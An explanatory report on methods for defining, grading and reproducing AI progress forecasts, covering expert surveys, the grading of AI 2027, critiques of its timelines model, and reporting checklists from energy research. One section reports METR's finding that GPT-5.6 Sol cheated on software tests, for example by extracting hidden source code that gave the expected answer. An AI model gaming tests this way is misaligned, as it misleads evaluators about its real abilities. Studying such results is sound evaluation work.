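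When an event has no convenient statistic, forecasters may let a panel decide the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts which of several descriptions of AI progress the panel's members would choose as closest to reality in 2030. According to a commenter under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, its report presented the answer as a plain probability and was then corrected. In the corrected text, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the "rapid" scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert who was certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose that scenario would also be certain that most of them wouldn't.

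### One survey, two dates

Forecasts can seem impossible to reconcile even when the outcome is carefully defined. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in October 2023. All had published in the previous year in one of six leading conferences or journals. They were 15% of the people contacted, according to the preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

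The survey asked different random groups about two events. The first, high-level machine intelligence, occurs when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, full automation of labour, is defined the same way but for every occupation instead of every task.

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tasks | Occupations |
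| What came before the question | An instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption | Questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers |
| Respondents, 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance, 2023 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance, 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 50% chance, December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecasts put the full automation of occupations 69 years after machines can do every task. But if an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so there should be no delay. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. The question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue undisturbed, and the question about occupations followed several concrete examples, which may have made respondents think of obstacles. In the preprint, they add that respondents may have pictured physical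 work only when they read about occupations, or may have thought that the machines had to be in use.

Under both definitions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. This is easy to misread, and Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A scenario author who writes that "researchers expect human-level AI by" some year could choose either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, and should print the definition next to the date.

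Researchers use the initials HLMI for the first event, but these don't identify a single definition either. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* reports a 2019 survey in which they stood for "human-level machine intelligence", defined as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The relevant tasks were those in O\*NET, an American database of occupations. This definition has a lower threshold than Grace's and is easier to check, since it specifies the tasks and the year for comparison.

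The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Either set of answers gives three points on the same curve, so the two forms should produce the same result. For high-level machine intelligence, however, the 50% point was 17 years away (about 2040) with fixed probabilities and 34 years away (about 2057) with fixed periods. The published date of 2047 gives both forms equal weight.

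Nobody knows which form is more accurate. In the second form, the 50% point falls between the 20-year and 50-year answers, so its date depends heavily on how the analysts draw the curve. An author who consults experts for a scenario should use both forms, or at least say which one produced the date.

Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's answers and averaged the curves. The average reaches 50% in 2047, but that isn't the median researcher's date. If three researchers put the chance by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 50%, even though two of the three think the event is more likely to come later or never.

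AI Impacts published its next survey round in September 2026 and introduces it on its website under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence is five years earlier than in the 2023 survey, and the date for full automation of labour is 18 years earlier. The two dates are now 56 years apart, and the gap still has no clear explanation. The answers date from December 2024, so a scenario that cites this as a 2026 survey would make the evidence seem 21 months more recent than it is. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the conferences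 from which the survey draws its sample.

### When the scoring rule decides

A precise event and a named source can still leave an outcome open if nobody has said how to score unusual behaviour. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the task horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways:

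| Treatment of cheating attempts | Task horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer.

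Suppose a scenario had claimed that the task horizon would pass 40 hours, one working week, by the end of June 2026. That claim would be false under METR's standard rule but true under the other two. The lowest and highest figures are about 4.6 doublings apart, or 19 months of progress at a doubling time of 129 days.

A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, but it may have been able to, so counting every such attempt as a failure could understate its ability. An author doesn't need to settle this question, but does need to choose a rule beforehand. For example, a scenario could state, "We use METR's estimate under its standard scoring. If METR calls the value unreliable, the claim stays open for another year and then counts as unresolved."

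The author should also check who controls the source. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

Grading a whole storyline means combining many claims, some with numbers and some without. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) did this for the first year of the project's scenario.

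For claims with numbers, the team estimated a "pace of progress", which compares how fast a quantity changed in reality with how fast it changed in the scenario. If revenue doubles in six months in the scenario but takes twelve months in reality, the pace is 50%. The team sorted 15 predictions into categories and combined the categories into an overall pace of between 58% and 66%, depending on whether it used means or medians, which it summarised as roughly 65%.

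Combining the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figure because it is most uncertain about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power, which can be tracked directly. That reason is sensible, but the grading doesn't mention any weights chosen before the results were known.

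The weights affect the dates that readers take away. This table stretches the story from 1 April 2025 at each pace and shows when its 2027 transition from automated coding to superintelligence would begin and end:

| Pace | How the predictions were combined | Transition begins | Transition ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Categories, lowest result | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | The team's summary figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
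| 75% | Individual predictions, mean | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Individual predictions, median | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The start moves by eleven months although every row uses the same evidence. The team also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and its adjusted estimate for the 65% case was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

One grade depended on which version of the forecast the team used. METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the project's April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the project originally shared, which contained an error. The team rightly reports both figures, because readers had relied on the graph and the model is better evidence of how well the method works.

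Later in 2026 the project revised its overall estimate to roughly 70–90%. By then it had dropped some expired predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, and split one of its measures in two, so some of the increase may come from the changed list of predictions and not from faster progress. The team could have separated these effects by also calculating the new figure for the old list. The biggest miss in the revised list was public attention to AI, which was flat in one opinion survey. The team wondered whether it had picked the wrong measure, since AI seemed far more prominent than a year before.

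For claims without numbers, the team quoted the story passage by passage and added verdicts such as "seems correct" or "fairly accurate". It judged most of these claims to be on pace. It also noted a clear miss, because the story put the leading American company three to nine months ahead and the actual lead was at most two months. The team admitted that the passage about companies training models to follow written rules was an easy prediction and had already been true at publication.

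### Testing the grade

A post on the blog Second Thoughts challenged the choice of metrics, arguing that the most important part of *AI 2027* is uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, and that uplift stood at only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the team had overestimated uplift at the start, so the trend line for uplift was lower than predicted throughout but had a similar slope.

Invented numbers help illustrate his answer. Suppose authors believe that AI currently multiplies the speed of research by 1.3 and forecast that it will reach 1.7 by the end of the year. They later conclude that the true multiplier was 1.1 at the start and 1.4 at the end. The multiplier then rose by 0.1 of the predicted 0.4 (a pace of 25%) when measured from their original starting point, and by 0.3 (a pace of 75%) when measured from the corrected one. A grade should include both figures, because the first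 shows whether AI is as useful as the scenario predicted and the second shows whether it is improving as fast.

Lifland added some confusion in a reply on the same blog, where he wrote that the pace was 17% slower than predicted. That would make it 83% of the predicted pace, but the team's explanation fits a pace of 17% much better. He also said that the calculation used an uplift estimate for February 2026, but a reply to a reader under the grading itself, on the AI Futures Project's blog, gave the cut-off as exactly the end of 2025. An author who publishes a grade should define its unit and cut-off in the main text.

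Averages can also hide differences between metrics. Second Thoughts cited a pace of 80% for revenue. Lifland pointed out that this figure averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario's prediction, with company valuation, which had moved at 44% of the predicted pace. By the time he replied, he thought valuation was about on trend with the scenario's prediction of $1 trillion for April 2026. A reader objected that OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion. Lifland put more trust in private markets, where investors were paying prices that implied slightly over $1 trillion. Naming a source for valuation in April 2025 would have prevented this dispute.

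Readers on the AI Futures Project's blog found further problems in the claims without numbers. One, who had expected daily or weekly retraining, asked how the team could call a prediction of "frequently" updated models correct when it had never defined the word. The reply was that the story doesn't have continual learning until early 2027, which addresses his expectation but doesn't define "frequently". Readers also noticed that the team hadn't graded the delay between a company's internal use of a model and its public release, which seemed much shorter in reality than in the story. One author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

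Some claims may have no good test. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade a statement such as "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. Authors should list such claims as ungradable, so that readers don't assume the claims left out of the score came true.

Authors who grade their own scenarios have many chances to favor themselves. The AI Futures Project chose the metrics and weights and estimated values that outsiders couldn't observe, such as uplift. Its low score for uplift suggests that it didn't abuse this freedom, and it published a spreadsheet with every quantitative prediction and result, so critics can redo the calculation. An outside grader would still be better for verdicts expressed in words rather than numbers. For example, the forum post *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades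 the main predictions of somebody else's essay as three on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

Scenarios also need a rule for scoring partial successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own forecasts, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its score is 48% if partial hits count for nothing and 57% if they count for half.

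A score also means little without other forecasters to compare it with. *AI 2027* predicted that the best result on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5%. Other forecasters were too optimistic as well, which makes its error look less poor. Respondents to the survey analysed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the result was 81%.

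Even a high score for 2025 would be only weak evidence about 2027. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a sudden leap, and argued that success with the first doesn't support the second. Lifland expects evidence that distinguishes the competing views to appear before the leap, though he thinks it will need careful interpretation. Authors can make this easier by asking a critic to put probabilities on the same claims. If the author gives a claim 90% and the critic gives it 85%, the evidence favours the author by a factor of only 1.06 when the claim comes true. If they give it 60% and 10%, the factor is six.

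## Reporting models and judgement so that others can reproduce the forecast

Readers can check how forecasters arrived at a forecast for 2030, though nobody can score it yet. There are three grades of reproduction, and each needs different disclosures.

| What the reader does | What the authors have to publish | What the reader can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the code | The code and its version, the input data, the number of runs | Whether the published numbers come from this code |
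| Rebuilds the result from the description | Equations, units, and the distribution and source of every parameter | Whether the code does what the authors think it does |
| Traces the judgement | Sensitivity tests and a log of every override | How much of the forecast comes from the model and how much from its authors |

The AI Futures Project's models are a good test case. The team published its code, parameters and reasons with *AI 2027*, offered money to anyone who found mistakes, and paid people who found them.

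### From task horizon to arrival date

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predict when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that would let the company use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The simpler of their two models starts from METR's task horizon at an 80% success rate, which they put at 15 minutes in early 2025, and extends it to the level a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median estimate for that level was 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.

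With 2,000 working hours in a year, Lifland's target requires

$n = \log_2\left(\frac{20{,}000}{0.25}\right) \approx 16.3$

doublings. The median for the first doubling is 4.5 months. If every doubling takes that long, they need 73 months in total. Lifland gave this exponential case a 45% chance. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. In the superexponential case the doublings need

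$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9} = 45\,(1 - 0.9^n) \approx 37$

months. The model then adds four months for making the coder cheap and fast enough. All of these are months of progress at the pace of 2024, and the model shortens them because AI helps with AI research. In Lifland's median case, AI multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. Algorithms account for half of all progress. The other half comes from computing power, which AI doesn't speed up in this model. Finally, the model subtracts 1.2 months because companies have better systems internally than the ones they release.

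This table shows the steps, calculated by hand from Lifland's median values and counting from 1 April 2025. It leaves out the forecast's assumed slowdown in investment and hiring at the end of the decade.

| Step | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings at the pace of 2024 | 73 months | 37 months |
| With cost and speed added | 77 months | 41 months |
| With AI speeding up research | 40 months | 21 months |
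| After subtracting the internal lead | 39 months | 20 months |
| Arrival | July 2028 | December 2026 |

The published simulation runs thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs at random each time. Lifland's median was August 2027, between the two dates in the table, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

He placed more weight on the second model, which gave December 2028. It starts from the date when AI reaches the level of the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to cross seven gaps between those tasks and real work. One gap is working without automatic feedback on whether the code is right.

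### Rebuilding the numbers

The hand calculation was possible because the authors published their parameters and the reasons for them. But a reader could easily misread "10 years" as calendar time, which would add two doublings and, in the exponential case, about ten months before any speed-up. Lifland added a note in May 2025 explaining that all durations are in working time.

The write-up gives enough of Lifland's reasoning for readers to reconstruct his estimate of the feedback gap and spot a small slip in it. He started with a range of 1 to 18 months for one part of the problem. He thought this part covered 5–50% of the gap, "so multiply by 2 to 10", although 5% implies multiplying by 20. He also thought earlier progress would leave only 10–50% of the work. He then asked OpenAI's language model o3-mini to combine the ranges, and it returned roughly 0.8 to 45 months.

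Treating the three ranges as independent lognormal 80% intervals, as the authors do for their gaps, gives 0.7 to 27 months. But if one part covers 5–50% of the whole, the multiplier should be 2 to 20. The same calculation then gives a median of 6 months and an interval of 0.8 to 45 months, exactly as published. So o3-mini's arithmetic was almost certainly right, and the "10" is probably a typing error. Rerunning the code would not have revealed this, because the code contains only the final range.

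Authors should also say how closely a rerun should match the published results. Lifland's May 2025 update lists the effect of each change to the models, based on 5,000 simulations, and he warns that the medians aren't precise to within one or two months. The biggest change in the simpler model, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, moved its median by 13 months. The update as a whole moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029, so anyone who cites "the AI 2027 model" without a version could mean either date.

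The same list shows why a change in the median isn't a full sensitivity test. Adding uncertainty about how quickly the doublings speed up moved the median by only one month. But in the hand calculation, the doublings take 51 months if each is 5% faster than the last and 28 months if each is 15% faster. The median barely moved because the faster and slower cases roughly cancel. Authors should report the range of results from varying one input, along with the shift in the median.

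### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 models. The team replied briefly at the time and in full in December, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. RAND's review of the field (Sarma and colleagues) recommends permanent institutions to test influential forecasting models. In this case a blogger did much of that testing, and the team paid him and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each.

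titotal's main target was the superexponential curve. However large $n$ gets, $45\,(1 - 0.9^n)$ never exceeds 45 months, so in this case the task horizon becomes infinite by the start of 2029 even without any help from AI research. The date doesn't depend on the starting value. If the best AI of 2025 had managed only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, the curve would reach infinity in the same month.

In the reply, the team argues that a user who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because the ease of doubling depends on what AI can already do. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it means users have to change both numbers together, even though they look independent in the code. Users can't know that unless the team tells them. Lifland had added a similar warning in May, saying he would also lower the probability of superexponential growth for a much shorter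 starting horizon.

The team gives two reasons for expecting superexponential growth. First, an AI that can do every task humans can do, however long, has an infinite task horizon by METR's definition, and no exponential curve reaches infinity in finite time. Second, extending the horizon from one month to two depends mostly on planning and correcting mistakes, and these skills carry over between long tasks better than specialist knowledge does. The first reason supports a steep curve eventually, but not necessarily before the superhuman coder arrives. The second applies more directly to that earlier period, but it rests on intuition. When Lifland estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he found that the chosen formula was too aggressive at short task lengths. The team kept the formula because it found no better one that was as simple.

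titotal also showed that several very different curves fit the past data about equally well, and the team agrees. The growth curve is therefore a judgement, although it sits in the code beside figures taken from measurements. In December the team added a disclaimer to the forecast that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". A table marking each parameter as measured, fitted or guessed would have been more useful, and the team could have published it in April.

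### Where the code and the text differed

The most consequential error was in how AI's speedup of research grows over time. Lifland meant the extra speed, the part of the multiplier above 1, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. The code instead grew the whole multiplier exponentially, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway to the superhuman coder, AI should have made algorithmic progress 1.87 times as fast, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast.

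With the intended formula, the hand calculation gives May 2029 instead of July 2028 in the exponential case, and May 2027 instead of December 2026 in the superexponential one. In the full simulation, the correction moved the median by about nine months. Together with the other fixes, most of which Johnson had prompted, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The team calls the change substantial but normal for such a young field, though it is large enough that anyone who planned around the first forecast should have wanted to know about it.

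The error came to light when titotal ran the model backwards, a test called a backcast. If the superhuman coder is 60 months of progress away, the multiplier in the published code drops below 1 less than three months before the starting date. That would mean AI had been slowing research down, which contradicted the team's own estimates for those years. A backcast takes little time, and the team admits that running one before publication would have caught the error. Rerunning the code couldn't have exposed it, since the code gave the same wrong answer every time. Rebuilding the model from the original text might not have exposed it either, because the text described the rate only as rising exponentially.

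The forum post *The practical value of flawed models* describes an earlier look at the code. Its author set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but missed how strange the curve was and several other problems that titotal later found. Access to code helps only if readers have time to question it, so authors should publish a few tests of their own, including a backcast.

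titotal also accused the authors of misrepresenting parts of the code. The clearest example is the RE-Bench forecast. The text showed a curve fitted to past scores, which reached the required level in 2026, and a casual reader would assume that the simulation used it. In fact the simulation used each forecaster's own range, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The authors had printed these ranges below the curve, so "misrepresenting" seems too strong, but they hadn't made clear how little the fit contributed. They have since added that the ranges are "informed by but not only derived from" it.

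A graph on the *AI 2027* website showed the task horizon rising along a curve that the model had not produced. Each doubling on the curve was supposed to be 15% easier than the last, while the model used 10%, and the code that drew the curve had a bug. Lifland had planned to replace the curve with a real model run but ran out of time. Members of the team later posted new METR results next to the curve as modest support for their prediction.

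The team replies that the drawn curve was higher in 2025 than typical model runs, so the new results would have looked even more favourable against the real model. Even if so, readers were comparing data with a line that no version of the model had produced. The caption of a forecast graph should identify the model run that produced the curve, or state that the authors drew it by hand.

### Why the middle run isn't the middle result

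A single run with every input set to its median can give a different date from the median of the simulated results, as the newspapers' mistake with 2034 showed.

One reason is that delays are lopsided, as in the earlier example with two stages. Lifland's feedback gap has a median of six months and a 90th percentile of 45, so it can be at most six months shorter than the median but more than three years longer. The second model adds seven such gaps. If they were independent, 52% of runs ($1 - 0.9^7$) would include at least one gap above its 90th percentile, a long delay that the run at median values leaves out. In the model, the gaps are assumed to be long or short together more often than chance, which lowers this percentage but doesn't remove the problem.

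Choosing between different curves can shift the result in the opposite direction. When Lifland's three kinds of growth are ordered from fastest to slowest, the median falls on exponential growth, because superexponential growth has only a 45% chance. A run at median values would then give July 2028, eleven months later than the simulated median of August 2027. Within a single kind of growth the difference is small, and the team reports checking this for the simpler model. Authors who publish a run at median values should also give the simulated median and say which curve they used.

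### What readers can change in the newer model

At the end of December 2025 the team replaced both models with one, the AI Futures Model, and put it on a website where readers can change the parameters and see how the forecast dates change. The new model drops the RE-Bench step and extends the forecast past automated coding to superintelligence. Its first milestone, the automated coder, is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

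The website lets people who can't program run sensitivity tests. But many visitors see only the default settings, which newspapers mistook for Kokotajlo's view. Each result should therefore appear next to the name of the forecaster whose parameters produced it.

Until 2026 the model estimated when the automated coder would arrive using only METR's task horizon. A later update added two alternatives, the revenue of the leading AI company and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies). Readers can switch between the three, and each author publishes the weights behind a combined forecast, so readers can see, for example, whether a date depends on the contested growth curve for task horizons.

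The team also published a version of the uplift method with only three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently doubles programmers' speed, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that programmers will be 20 times as fast when the automated coder arrives. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

$5 \times \log_2(19) \approx 21$

months. A reader can check this with a pocket calculator. If AI makes programmers only 1.5 times as fast today, the extra speed has to double once more and the wait grows by five months.

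Even in this small model, Kokotajlo overrode survey data. Surveys of Anthropic's employees, corrected for one unusually strong model, suggested that the extra speed doubled every 3.5 months, which would shorten the wait to about 15 months. He chose a doubling time of five months, partly because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower. He may well be right to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity, but a reader who saw only "5 months" in a table would take it for a measurement.

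He found it striking that all three methods gave roughly the same date. But the same person chose the parameters for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent studies would be. The authors say they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters, and that Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his parameters. Few forecasters disclose this, and it lets readers judge how much weight to give the agreement.

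### Logging the overrides

A forecaster's final view often differs from the model's output, and the difference can matter more than anything in the code. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's all-things-considered median in January 2026 was about 1.5 years later than his model's result for the automated coder, and about 1.5 years earlier for expert-level AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work.

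Together, these two adjustments make the interval between the two medians three years shorter than in the model. That interval is the time governments would have to react once coding is automated. Readers who knew only that he had moved expert-level AI forward by 1.5 years would miss half of the change.

Lifland shortened the later stage because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy, both of which could speed up progress. Later in 2026, he explained his adjustment to the earlier stage again and gave two main reasons for expecting a later date. The model might contain unknown mistakes, and a shortage of suitable training data might slow AI progress more than the model assumes.

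An allowance for unknown mistakes is hard to check, but Lifland's can be partly checked against later corrections to the models. In April 2025 the two models gave him medians of August 2027 and December 2028, but his final answer was 2030, partly because he thought the models might contain mistakes. After the corrections, the simpler model gave November 2029. The corrections justified his distrust, but they don't show that 2030 is the right date.

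A log can record all of this in a few lines:

| Forecast | Model's median | Final median | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, April 2025 (Lifland) | August 2027 and December 2028 | 2030 | Possible mistakes and missing factors; other methods gave later dates |
| Expert-level AI, January 2026 (Lifland) | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | No automation of chip research or the wider economy in the model |
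| Automated coder, later in 2026 (Kokotajlo) | The model's date | One month earlier | *AI 2027* seemed to be coming true at about 75% of its predicted pace |

Readers can use such a log to check for double counting. In the last row, Kokotajlo treats the pace of *AI 2027* as further evidence, but the team measured that pace partly with task horizons, revenue and uplift, three quantities the model already uses. The overlap matters little for a one-month adjustment, but a larger one would need a better argument.

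The log should also state what the final forecast assumes. Until the 2026 update, the team's documents implied that its final dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some authors had assumed no such slowdown. The team now forecasts what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who compares these conditional forecasts with the earlier dates may think the team changed its mind when a difference comes from the new assumption.

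### How the model relates to the story

The team took the computing figures and the AI systems' goals in *AI 2027* from its early forecasts, but used the timelines model mainly to explain its reasoning. Kokotajlo writes on LessWrong that the security forecast confirmed that China would probably steal the AI and helped with details such as cyberattacks. His median of 2027, which set the date of the story, rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the second timelines model.

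The website summed up all these links by describing the scenario as "informed by" trend extrapolations, wargames and other evidence. That wording is accurate, as the team says, but it covers everything from a copied number to a check made months later. Readers need to know which kind of link applies to judge how a mistake in the model affects the story. The nine-month bug changed no date in *AI 2027*, because the dates didn't come from the code. The model's agreement with the story was also only modest support for it, because the modellers already knew which year the story used when they chose their parameters.

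A short note under each model could prevent both misreadings. For example:

> We chose 2027 before we built this model, then used the model to check that choice. We would have changed the date if the model had given 2027 or earlier less than a 10% chance. Only the computing figures in the story come directly from our computing forecast.

The 10% is invented, but authors should state a limit like this before they run the model. Otherwise they can call almost any result consistent with the story.

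### Text drafted by language models

When a language model drafts a report, even the authors may be unable to reproduce it. Sarma and colleagues produced their RAND review this way between October and December 2025 and describe the process in detail. The lead researcher wrote outlines, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5 turned them into drafts using knowledge from their training. The researchers checked the drafts and sent problems back to the models, repeating this dozens of times. The researchers made the substantive decisions, but the models wrote most of the prose.

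The researchers also list the errors they found. The models invented papers, gave wrong publication years, attributed quotations to the wrong people, mixed up concepts and overstated how confident sources were. Each co-author then checked every reference independently. They saw no sign that the errors biased the analysis in one direction, though they acknowledge that different models might share blind spots. They don't report how many errors they corrected, so readers can't estimate how many remain.

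RAND admits that exact replication "may not be feasible or desirable", because developers had already updated or replaced the models and the same prompts might work differently on new ones. This is tolerable for a literature review, because a reader who doubts a sentence can check the source it cites, which is a better test than generating the sentence again.

A scenario has fewer sources to look up. If a language model proposes that insurers will demand human signatures on code, no citation can show whether that is a considered judgement or an echo of something in its training data. A recent model may well have learned from *AI 2027* itself, in which case its agreement with that scenario would be poor confirmation. Authors should therefore separate the ideas a model contributed from the wording, and keep the prompts and rejected drafts even if nobody can rerun them. They might write:

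> Claude Opus 4.5 drafted the text from our outline in November 2025. The outline, dates and probabilities are ours. The model suggested the insurers' demand for signatures, and we kept it after two insurance lawyers told us it was plausible. We have published the outline, all prompts and the first draft.

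## Reporting checklists in energy, epidemic and expert-panel research

Researchers in other fields have included many of these disclosures in checklists. Three are especially useful to AI scenario writers: one for energy scenarios, one for epidemic forecasts (EPIFORGE 2020) and one for studies in which a panel of experts tries to reach agreement (ACCORD). They cover what researchers should report and leave the choice of research method open.

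### The energy-scenario checklist

Like AI scenarios, energy scenarios combine storylines with models, extend decades ahead and are often used to advise governments. Cao, Cebulla and colleagues (2016) argued in *Raising awareness in model-based energy scenario studies* that even experts often couldn't retrace how such a study reached its results, and proposed a 20-item transparency checklist.

The five authors belonged to a German research school on energy scenarios. They began with a workshop in which researchers answered set questions about two published studies, then revised their checklist after interviews with other experts and a session with 35 energy modellers. They acknowledge that modellers dominated the group, so the checklist probably reflects what modellers want to know about each other's work better than what a minister would want to know.

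The items run from a study's authors and funders, through its data and models, to its recommendations. Under item 8, on the storyline, authors describe the narrative, how its main driving forces are related, the method they used to construct it, and any normative assumptions, such as a political target for greenhouse gas emissions. This item is easy to satisfy, since one sample answer is "Intuitive scenario construction (no specific method)". That answer would be honest for many AI scenarios and better than none, but readers wouldn't learn from it which other storylines the authors considered, and the checklist has no item for discarded storylines.

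Item 10 is a fact sheet for the model, listing its type, region, sectors, time horizon, time step and treatment of uncertainty. One sample answer reads "Global, 2005–2050, hourly time steps". Readers can use the fact sheet to compare two studies quickly, but it doesn't require authors to explain why they stopped at 2050 or chose hourly steps, even though a longer step can remove batteries from an energy plan entirely.

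The last four items concern how far readers can rely on the results. Item 17 is sensitivity analysis, which shows how the results change when the inputs do. Item 18 is robustness, which here means comparing the results with those of similar models. AI forecasters should compare their results with somebody else's model, not with another method whose parameters they chose themselves.

Under item 19, authors explain how each recommendation follows from the results. Cao and colleagues report that, while they were developing the checklist, the lack of such explanations was a major criticism of existing energy studies. The Centre for Future Generations would have had difficulty satisfying this item when it called non-disruptive AI scenarios unlikely.

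Item 20 covers the uncertainty of the results and the value judgements behind the advice. One sample answer is that a scenario's oil price is known only to be possible. An exploratory AI scenario could use the same wording, but a predictive one should also include an estimate of how likely the outcome is.

Cao and colleagues also offer a short version of the checklist that can serve as a second table of contents. It lists the 20 items next to an empty column for page numbers, so a reader can turn straight to the sensitivity tests, for example. A list like this would have helped readers of *AI 2027* find the authors' medians. In a scenario published online, links could replace the page numbers.

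Nobody enforces the checklist. Authors fill it in themselves and decide whether the page they list for each question answers it. Cao and colleagues rely on good scientific conduct to ensure that the answers are adequate.

### Two trials of the energy checklist

Hülk, Müller and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency, reproducibility, and quality of energy system analyses*, tried the checklist on a study by their own institute, the Reiner Lemoine Institut, about heat and electricity supply in a German region. They counted 45 questions in the checklist, since many items contain more than one, and could answer 31 of them (69%).

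They also sorted the questions by purpose. The study met 93% of the criteria for transparency and 73% for reproducibility, but only 47% for quality. If each question belongs to a single category, these percentages can only correspond to 14 of 15, 8 of 11 and 9 of 19 questions, so 10 of the 14 unanswered questions would concern quality. The gaps included the documentation of assumptions, uncertainties and validation (tests of whether the model behaves as it should).

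Standard fact sheets on an open energy platform contained answers to 53% of all the questions. A team that uses one model for several studies could fill in most of such a sheet only once. Hülk and colleagues suggest closing the remaining gaps with better fact sheets and a scenario log. However, they were assessing their own institute's work, and an outsider might have found fewer answers.

Junne, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *How to assess the quality and transparency of energy scenarios*, used criteria based mainly on the checklist to assess, as outsiders, three influential publications: a climate protection scenario for Germany, the European Union's reference scenario and the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*. All three clearly reported their authors, funding, region and time horizon. None explained how the modellers had validated their models or included explicit sensitivity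 analyses of individual scenarios, and all three described poorly how the models exchanged data.

Even a clearly reported time horizon can cause problems. The European publication's reference scenario ran to 2050, but its six policy scenarios stopped in 2030. Junne and colleagues warn that such short scenarios may be inconsistent with long-term climate goals or leave out higher costs after 2030. Reporting both end years under item 10 could still have left readers with this problem, because the item doesn't require a reason for choosing them.

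Junne and colleagues acknowledge that three publications are too few to generalise from. They also read only the main reports and their supplements, so they may have missed explanations in journal articles. But in both trials, authors reported basic facts well and neglected validation and uncertainty. An AI scenario could easily have the same weakness, since its authors can look up its final year in seconds, while a backcast or sensitivity test takes extra work.

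### EPIFORGE for epidemic forecasts

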